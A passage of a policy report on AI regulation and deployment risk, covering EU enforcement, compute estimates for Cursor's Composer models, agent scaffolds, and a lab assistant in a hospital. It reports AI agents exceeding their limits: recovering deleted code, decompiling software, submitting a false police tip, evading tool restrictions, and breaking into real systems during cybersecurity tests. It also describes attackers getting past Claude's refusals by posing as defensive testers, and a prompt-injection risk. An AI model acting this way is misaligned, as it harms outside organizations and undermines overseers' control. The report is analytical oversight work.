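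Two of the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organizations over the summer. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts model testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, regulators would have less control over the stage at which developers assess their models' capabilities.

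Enforcement also depends on staff. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit will have to rely heavily on what providers and their customers report. The AI Office has opened a channel through which downstream firms, such as the IT company that could not get its documents from OpenAI, can complain about a provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.

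National authorities generally enforce the rules for a system that one firm builds on another's model, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Downstream firms already have some duties. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, for instance, and certain manipulative uses are illegal. But until December 2027, an employer that sees its recruitment system going wrong has no duty under Article 26 to stop using it. For a hospital using AI built into a medical device, the same duty starts in August 2028. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and medical safety, may require them to act sooner.

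## Cursor's Composer 2: a product model trained on top of Kimi K2.5

Few companies that modify a model use enough compute to exceed the EU's one-third threshold, but Cursor almost certainly did. Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents that write, run and fix programs. In March 2026 it launched a coding model, Composer 2, without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi after users spotted references to the model and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery.

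Moonshot did not object. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorized commercial partnership. Customers had more reason to object, because at launch they did not know which model underlay Composer 2 and so could not look up whether anyone had tested that model for dangerous capabilities.

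In a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, then wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base, or about nine times the EU's threshold.

### From Kimi to a coding agent

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the model. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 based on its coding knowledge, how well it tracked a program's state and predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently it would run. Cursor then trained it in two main phases.

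1. Cursor continued the model's original training on a large collection of data, mostly code. It used most of the compute on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then moved to longer ones and finished with a short round of specific coding tasks.
2. Cursor trained the model by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product. The model tried each problem several times, using tools to edit files, run commands and search the web. Cursor scored the results and adjusted the model toward the better attempts.

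In the second phase, Cursor also trained the model to summarize its work as it went, so that it could continue tasks too long to fit in its memory.

| Test, in percent | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's engineers) | 36.0 | 59.1 | 61.3 | 63.2 on a harder version, where Composer 2 scored 52.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing bugs in public projects) | 65.1 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
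| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 47.3 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

Cursor ran the first three models in its own scaffold. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's score, so the gain on that test may come mostly from fitting the model to Cursor's software. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still scores about 11 points higher than Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5.

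Cursor found that reinforcement learning improved the model's results on both the average attempt and the best of several, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. Even a thorough test of Kimi K2.5 would miss these new abilities. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at problems it could already solve on some attempts. If that were the case here, a tester who gave Kimi K2.5 enough attempts could have discovered most of what Composer 2 would later do.

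Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026. It started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, and Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. That is 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model, or 17 times the EU's threshold.

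### Estimating the total compute

Robinson gave a share, not a total, but Moonshot's papers contain enough information to estimate the total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so the estimate should use 32 billion. Using all the parameters would make the result more than thirty times too high.

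Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as its team reports in *Kimi K2* (2025). To make K2.5, it trained that model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, plus 0.7 trillion from longer material, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The estimate is then:

- Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- the further training for K2.5: 6 × 32 billion × 15.7 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
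- the whole base: about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Composer 2, if the base is 25%: about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- Composer 2.5, if the base is 15%: about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This rests on three assumptions. The first is that Cursor uses "the base" to mean both of Moonshot's training runs. The chart on Cursor's product page, which lists Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 separately beside Cursor's own training, supports this. The second is that Moonshot's remaining work, such as reinforcement learning and generating synthetic text, was small enough to ignore. The third is that Cursor's percentages refer to arithmetic operations. If they refer to time on graphics processors, they may overstate Cursor's share, because processors that generate attempts for reinforcement learning often do fewer operations per hour.

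| Assumption | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Cursor's own training was half as large, because "the base" meant only the second Kimi run or because Cursor counted processor time | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Moonshot's unreported work doubled the base | 4.8 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |

Every figure in the table is between 10^25 and 10^26, so the uncertainty does not change which legal thresholds the models cross. Composer 2 would fall below 10^25 only if Cursor's training used less than two thirds as much compute as the base model's, instead of three times as much. Composer 2.5 would reach 10^26 only if the base model's compute were 2.5 times the main estimate.

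### What the EU and California would require

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On the main estimate, Kimi K2.5 is below that threshold and Composer 2 is above it, with Cursor's share alone at about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If Cursor supplies Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk and would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Moonshot would have no such duty for Kimi K2.5 unless the Commission designated that model as posing systemic risk.

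Cursor could reply that a coding model isn't general-purpose. That argument seems weak, because Cursor's own report mentions users who have Composer answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. Cursor could also try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer lags behind the most advanced models, although the company advertises Composer 2.5 as "frontier-level coding".

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that modifies a model therefore can't avoid the law by treating each round of training as a separate model. Composer 2 reaches about 25% of the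 threshold, and Composer 2.5 about 40%.

SB 53 is less clear about compute that another company supplied. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading there may be no frontier developer to hold responsible. This ambiguity doesn't affect Composer, which is below the threshold either way, but it could affect a company that does what Cursor did with a larger base model.

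The law's heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and use thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents.

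Cursor's revenue in 2025 was probably close to that limit. Digital Applied reports that its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, and eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* cites a report that it had grown tenfold in under a year. Annualized revenue projects a recent period over twelve months, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the year's revenue. If Cursor's annualized revenue grew steadily from $100 million at the start of January to $1 billion at the start of November, the company earned about $330 million in those ten months. November and December would add $170 million if growth stopped and $210 million if it continued, for a total of roughly $490 million to $540 million.

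That calculation matters less now because Cursor and its affiliates together are well over the limit. Cursor's annualized revenue was reportedly near $2.6 billion by June 2026, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). tbreak reports that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts xAI's 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion.

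Composer 2.5 therefore falls outside California's rules only because it used too little compute. When Cursor released it, the company also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the new model would use about 4 × 10^26 operations, or more than 2 × 10^26 even on the lowest estimate in the table. Either amount would make it a frontier model under SB 53, and it would be clearer who trained it because it would not be built on another developer's base model.

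### What the developers and governments have tested

Cursor's technical report covers coding benchmarks and tests of whether Composer 2 follows instructions, handles vague requests, and avoids editing code when a user has only asked a question. But neither the report's main text nor the launch post for Composer 2.5 describes any test of whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Cursor has also not disclosed its additional training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so outsiders cannot judge from the data what the model may have learned.

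Moonshot's papers focus on coding, reasoning, vision and agents. Moonshot is not known to have published worst-case tests like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, so Cursor had no such results to rely on for Kimi K2.5.

Companies that host Kimi K2.5 don't supply the missing information either. In Microsoft's catalog entry, *FW Kimi K2.5*, the section on out-of-scope uses says only that the provider has not supplied this information. NVIDIA warns on its page for the model that anyone who builds it into a system needs to test it further with data from their own use. This is sensible advice, but the deployer still has to work out which harms to test for.

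Governments have tested two models related to Kimi K2.5, but no government evaluation of K2.5 itself appears to be public. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the same family, in November 2025. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 42.2% for gpt-oss and 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, below gpt-oss (49.5%) and GPT-5 (73.5%). CAISI also tested scientific knowledge, but its published results include no test of biological misuse.

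The second evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a later model. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It took control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

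These evaluations suggest that the Kimi models were behind the frontier in cyberattacks but improving quickly. They can't show how good Composer 2 is, because Kimi K2 Thinking was trained without the additional 15 trillion tokens used for K2.5 and without Cursor's training, and Kimi K3 is a different model.

### Whether a coding model needs a threshold

Cursor built Composer for programmers, which lowers some risks. Training mostly on code seems unlikely to teach a model much about growing or releasing a pathogen. Composer is also available only through Cursor's own products and a kit for building agents on them. Cursor keeps its version closed, so it has the control that Moonshot gave up and can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model.

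However, Composer 2's focus on coding makes cybersecurity testing more important. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. A month later, Cursor reported that Composer 2 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on CursorBench and only one to three points lower on the two public benchmarks. These scores are a good reason to run the cybersecurity tests on Composer 2, though they don't prove similar hacking ability, since OpenAI may have trained its model on security work that Cursor left out.

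In the worst-case study of gpt-oss, the model's hacking failures came mostly from general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor tool use. Cursor's training addresses several of these weaknesses. Large-scale training on ordinary software work might therefore improve hacking ability more than the narrow training on hacking puzzles did, even if no one involved has cyberattacks in mind.

The two fields already overlap in Cursor's results. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored those tasks as zero. The filters may have been overcautious, but they evidently flagged tasks in a standard coding test as security risks.

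Composer 2.5 also learned to get around limits during its training. In one exercise, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to reimplement it. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and described them publicly. Decompiling software is an ordinary skill for security researchers and attackers. A model that does it without being asked could also endanger the customer whose systems it is working in.

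Biology calls for less testing, but probably still some. Composer may retain Kimi K2.5's knowledge of biology, and the additional training may have weakened the original model's refusals. Cursor could give both models the same biology questions and dangerous requests and compare the answers. If Composer scored no higher and refused as often, and Kimi K2.5 had already been fully assessed, there would be little reason to repeat the full assessment.

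Cursor already runs large evaluations throughout training, so cost is a poor reason to skip such tests at this scale. A harder problem is that the model keeps changing. Cursor says on its product page that it uses customers' interactions as a training signal and releases improved versions of Composer several times a day. It could not run expert studies on each version, so it would need quick automated checks and a rule for when a change is large enough to require a full test.

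### Who decides for Composer

Neither Moonshot nor Cursor is among the twelve developers on METR's list of published frontier safety policies. According to Digital Applied, Moonshot's license requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5". Nothing in this arrangement required Cursor to test Composer 2.

Cursor has also relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with which it competes. Suppose a programmer asks an OpenAI model in Cursor for an exploit, gets a refusal, and switches to Composer. OpenAI's rating, refusals and monitoring no longer apply, although the person, the editor and the code are the same. Cursor is the only company that can see both requests, and it decides whether to treat the second with as much suspicion as the first.

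SpaceXAI now has a say in that decision. As xAI, it was one of the twelve developers on METR's list, so Cursor now has a parent company with a safety policy. The two have so far released their joint work under SpaceXAI's Grok name. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the first such model in July, and Cursor called Grok 4.6, released in August, an early look at what the two can build together. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the Cursor product became Grok Build on 30 November but keeps Cursor's agent software.

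Composer 2.5 was still available after the name change. SpaceXAI could test Composer 2.5 against the thresholds it uses for Grok, but California's law would not require this. The framework that a large developer must publish covers only its frontier models, and Composer 2.5 appears to be too small to count as one.

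## Agents built on a model that was rated without them

Cursor retrained its model, but many other firms leave the weights as the developer rated them and build an agent around them. The agent's capabilities then also depend on its scaffold, its tools and the number of attempts it gets, all of which the deployer chooses.

### What the developer's tests already cover

Developers test their models as agents. OpenAI defines its highest tier for cyberattacks partly by what a "tool-augmented model" can do. Astra had a team of helper agents and more than a day to work in its browser attack. A typical customer's agent, which might sort invoices with three tools and a two-minute limit, is far weaker. Because OpenAI's testers built a stronger agent, the rating covers many agents that OpenAI has never seen.

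It doesn't cover every agent, though. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common kinds of assessment, and a better scaffold can undermine each of them.

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer already considers safe. The comparison can mislead if a later scaffold helps the new model much more than it would have helped the old one.
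- A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model has a skill without which an attack would fail, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. A scaffold can sometimes make up for a missing skill. Better software might, for example, have made up for gpt-oss's poor timing of commands.
- A threat simulation runs a large part of an attack from start to finish, for instance by giving novices the same task with and without the model. This comes closest to real use, but the result still depends on the tools that the testers supplied.

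A High or Critical rating is fairly safe to carry over to an agent built on the rated model, but a rating below High can become outdated as scaffolds improve. If testers get a model to break into a hardened system, the model has that ability whatever scaffold a customer uses. If they fail, they have learned only that the model did not manage it with their tools in the time they gave it, which is why OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound.

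OpenAI also uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A test result that is only a lower bound on the model's capability can't do this unless the developer leaves a margin between the result and the threshold. OpenAI says it applies "appropriate safety margins" but does not say how large they are. Whether a margin is wide enough depends on how much a deployer's software can add to the model's capability.

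### How much tools, scaffolds and extra attempts add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much people can improve a model after its initial training. It reviews published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and ways of generating better data. Because each kind helps with different tasks, the paper converts the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method.

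If S(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and S*(C) is the score of the same model with the improvement, the gain g is the number that satisfies

S(g × C) = S*(C)

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 40% on a test, and giving it a browser raises its score to 52%. If a model without a browser would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to reach 52%, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

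Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model's performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The methods were also cheap, with any fine-tuning they required typically costing less than 1% of the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues concluded that such improvements may be hard to govern because so many actors could make them.

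Legal thresholds based on training compute do not count these gains. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. With a scaffold worth a factor of five in training compute, it could match a plain model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the test in question. That plain model is above the threshold, but the presumption would not apply to the scaffolded one because the scaffold adds nothing to its training compute.

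The study is a limited guide to agents built today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a gain on one benchmark may not appear on another. Developers have also adopted many of these methods since 2023 in their own training and testing. A deployer who adds a browser to a model that its developer already tested with one probably gains very little.

Later results for particular models are mixed. In OpenAI's worst-case study, better elicitation did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking, apart from the gains from making many more attempts. The scaffold mattered more for Kimi K2.5, which scored about eight points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual in Moonshot's own tests than in Cursor's scaffold, though the companies' other settings may also have differed. Still, a margin of less than eight points on a test like this could disappear when someone else runs the model.

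In this case the model's developer got a higher score than Cursor, even though Cursor's main business is software for coding agents. A deployer's scaffold can easily be worse than the one the developer used, especially if the deployer built it for a different model.

Extra attempts can matter more than better tools. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^n:

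| Attempts | Chance of at least one complete attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

A tester who ran only three attempts would probably have reported that the model could not complete the attack. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even without writing sophisticated software, a deployer who lets an agent retry all night may therefore see abilities that a shorter test did not reveal.

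A deployer could in principle settle the matter with its own relative assessment, running the same cybersecurity tests on the plain model and on its agent, and asking for a full assessment if the agent did much better. In practice, the developer's safeguards interfere with these tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had some of their prompts refused or passed to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, and a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log event. A tester who missed that event could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

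Such a test is still useful to the deployer because it measures what customers can get from the product with its safeguards on. But it can't replace the developer's finding, which covers what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

### A spying campaign run through a coding agent

Attackers also build scaffolds. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes is Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

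The group wrote software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The software tracked progress, combined the results and controlled when the attack moved to the next phase, so an operation could continue over several days. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

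| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organizations and set up the false story |
| Finding a way in | Mapped systems, found a flaw and wrote an attack (1 to 4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
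| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours in another example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct. But Claude's mistakes slowed the group down, because the operators had to check its results. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

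Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group mainly contributed the software that connected these tools to Claude and coordinated the work. A developer would have missed much of what made the campaign possible if it had tested only whether Claude could write a good exploit, and could have anticipated more by testing Claude with similar coordinating software. The case is weaker evidence of what an ordinary company's scaffold would add, because this group was well funded and professionally organized.

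Anthropic discovered the campaign after sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organizations. Nobody on the deployer's side would have reported the campaign, because the attackers were the deployer. For deliberate misuse of this kind, the developer's monitoring of API traffic is hard to replace, although here the detection came too late for some victims.

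### A false tip to the police

An agent can also cause harm that nobody involved intends. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

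No capability threshold would have helped here. Filling in a web form takes little ability, and the harm would have been far less severe than any covered by a frontier safety policy. Claude could send the tip because it had permission to submit forms on live websites. The police site's spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four groups. Some involved websites run by American federal, state or local agencies. Each kind of action depended on a permission that someone could have limited:

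| What Claude did | A limit that could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Allow requests only to approved sites, in approved forms |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Let the agent read pages but require a person's approval to submit anything |
| Got around a token or fee that restricted access to data | End the task when a site denies access |
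| Used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool | Block those services and check where each link leads |

Anthropic found that the known cases had minimal impact. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This trait probably also helps a model in capability tests. A developer who trained gpt-oss not to give up too early might also make it more likely to bypass a login page. The link-shortening cases also show that a written limit is not enough if the agent can find a way around it, so the software that runs the tools has to enforce the limit.

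More serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

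In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for an invoice agent, but less reassuring for a security company whose agent has reduced refusals, works on live networks and is told to break into systems. Such a company also can't rely on telling the agent that the systems are real. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

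These incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of records, which contained the fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other cases as serious. Few deployers could search on that scale, and a deployer that keeps no log of its agent's actions could not search at all.

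### A safety margin, or a trigger based on permissions

One response is to have developers test each model with the strongest agents they can build, add a margin for later improvements, and require safeguards whenever the result comes close to a threshold. A developer can do this work once for all its customers. If a deployer only connects a few tools to a model, the developer's test agent will nearly always be stronger than the deployer's.

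The margin can't cover every agent that deployers might build. Williams and colleagues count scaffolding, like fine-tuning, as a way of modifying a model, and point out that developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification. A margin wide enough for a twentyfold compute-equivalent gain might put many ordinary models over the threshold and impose costly safeguards on customers who don't need them. Some agents will exceed a narrower margin. The firms most likely to exceed it are those that build large teams of agents for security research or laboratory work and run them for a long time. They should ask the developer whether its tests covered anything similar, and request a new test if not.

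Even a perfect margin would not cover cases like the false police tip. OpenAI has tiers for loss of control, which account for a model's potential for unauthorized action, but it calls most of them exploratory. The tiers also describe the model rather than the agent built on it, and the same model can be harmless in one company's agent and dangerous in another's.

Alternatively, the deployer can set its own trigger by requiring a review, whatever the model's rating, when there is a change in what the agent may do or in how many people and systems it can affect. Obvious triggers would include permission to submit forms, spend money or run code on outside systems, as well as certain combinations of abilities. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, discusses the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, reads content from untrusted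 sources and has a way to send information out. An attacker can then use a web page to instruct the agent to leak the data. An agent that summarizes public news may have no access to private data, but connecting it to the company's email would give it all three.

Developers already leave some of these choices to their customers. When Anthropic gave API customers a tool for fetching web pages, it advised them to use it only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). Anthropic also limits which addresses the tool can open, but the researcher Ayush Paul later found a flaw in that protection in Claude's chat product. Such a flaw would have posed little risk to a deployer who had kept sensitive data away from the tool.

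A trigger should also account for scale. Suppose an agent does something unauthorized in one of every 10,000 tasks. A firm that runs 200 tasks a day can expect this about once every 50 days, and a person might catch it. A firm that runs 20,000 a day can expect it twice a day. The two firms may use the same model with the same rating, but the larger one needs automatic checks that stop unauthorized actions before they happen.

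Anthropic has responded to its own incidents mainly by controlling access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whatever the model's rating, until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents.

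This is good evidence that deployers need a trigger of their own. Anthropic, like OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, had to control what its models could reach, however well it knew their capabilities. The developer's margin remains the better protection against deliberate catastrophic misuse, since an attacker won't review its own permissions. The deployer is better placed to protect against unintended harm, because it grants the permissions and can revoke them within minutes. But a company that sells a web research agent can't switch off web access as Anthropic did for its tests. It has to decide which sites the agent may change, which actions need a person's approval, and what failure would make it withdraw the product.

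## A narrow biology or health product on a model rated High

Some products only answer questions, so they have few permissions to limit. A hypothetical hospital group builds a laboratory-protocol assistant for its own staff. About 400 technicians and scientists ask it how to prepare a sample, why a test failed, or what to change before running it again. The assistant searches the group's written procedures and drafts an answer. It runs on GPT-5.5 through the API. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for biology, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's report on a life-sciences version of the same model.

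### The attacker and the technician

A High rating means roughly that the model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. The hospital's situation differs from that threat model on every point.

| | OpenAI's High rating for biology | The hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A novice with basic relevant training who wants to cause harm | Trained staff, nearly all of them trying to do their jobs |
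| Access | Anyone can open an account, but laboratories and materials are hard to get | Only named employees can log in, and they already work in a laboratory |
| Likely harms | An attack that could kill thousands of people | A wrong test result, a ruined sample, a leaked patient record |
| Baseline | The tools of 2021 | The hospital's written procedures and an experienced colleague |
| Who would notice | OpenAI's monitors and reviewers | A supervisor, a quality check, or nobody until a patient gets the wrong treatment |

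Suppose a technician asks the assistant how to dilute a standard solution, the reference sample used to calibrate an instrument, and following the answer makes the solution half as strong as it should be. The instrument may then report every patient's result at about twice its true value. OpenAI's monitors would not flag the exchange, because neither the question nor the answer poses a weapons risk.

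Patient data can also leak unnoticed. A technician might paste in a patient's record to ask why a result looks odd. If the assistant saves conversations in a shared, searchable history, it could later show that record to someone at another hospital who has no right to see it. None of the biology tests in OpenAI's system card would detect this.

The tests are more relevant to the problem of wrong protocols, because in three of the six the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. But OpenAI uses them to judge whether the model is skilled enough to be dangerous, and a model can be that skilled and still make too many mistakes for a hospital to use. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is also rated High, scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench, a separate OpenAI test based on real laboratory protocols. GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%.

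Newer models also make many mistakes in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. They graded each agent's choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

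This illustrates why a capability finding is weak evidence of reliability. Testers looking for dangerous abilities supply such hints on purpose, but a busy technician who doesn't know the answer can't supply them. The LabBench tasks come from drug discovery and genomics, so they are probably harder than a hospital's routine work. OpenAI's later *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test closer to the hospital's needs, with 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data.

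### What trials with novices have found

The High definition is about what people can do with a model, so the most direct way to check it is to give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare what they can do. Such trials became more urgent in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

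Novices do much better with AI on tasks they can complete at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat the control group on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

The evidence from physical laboratories is much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory on tasks that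 imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
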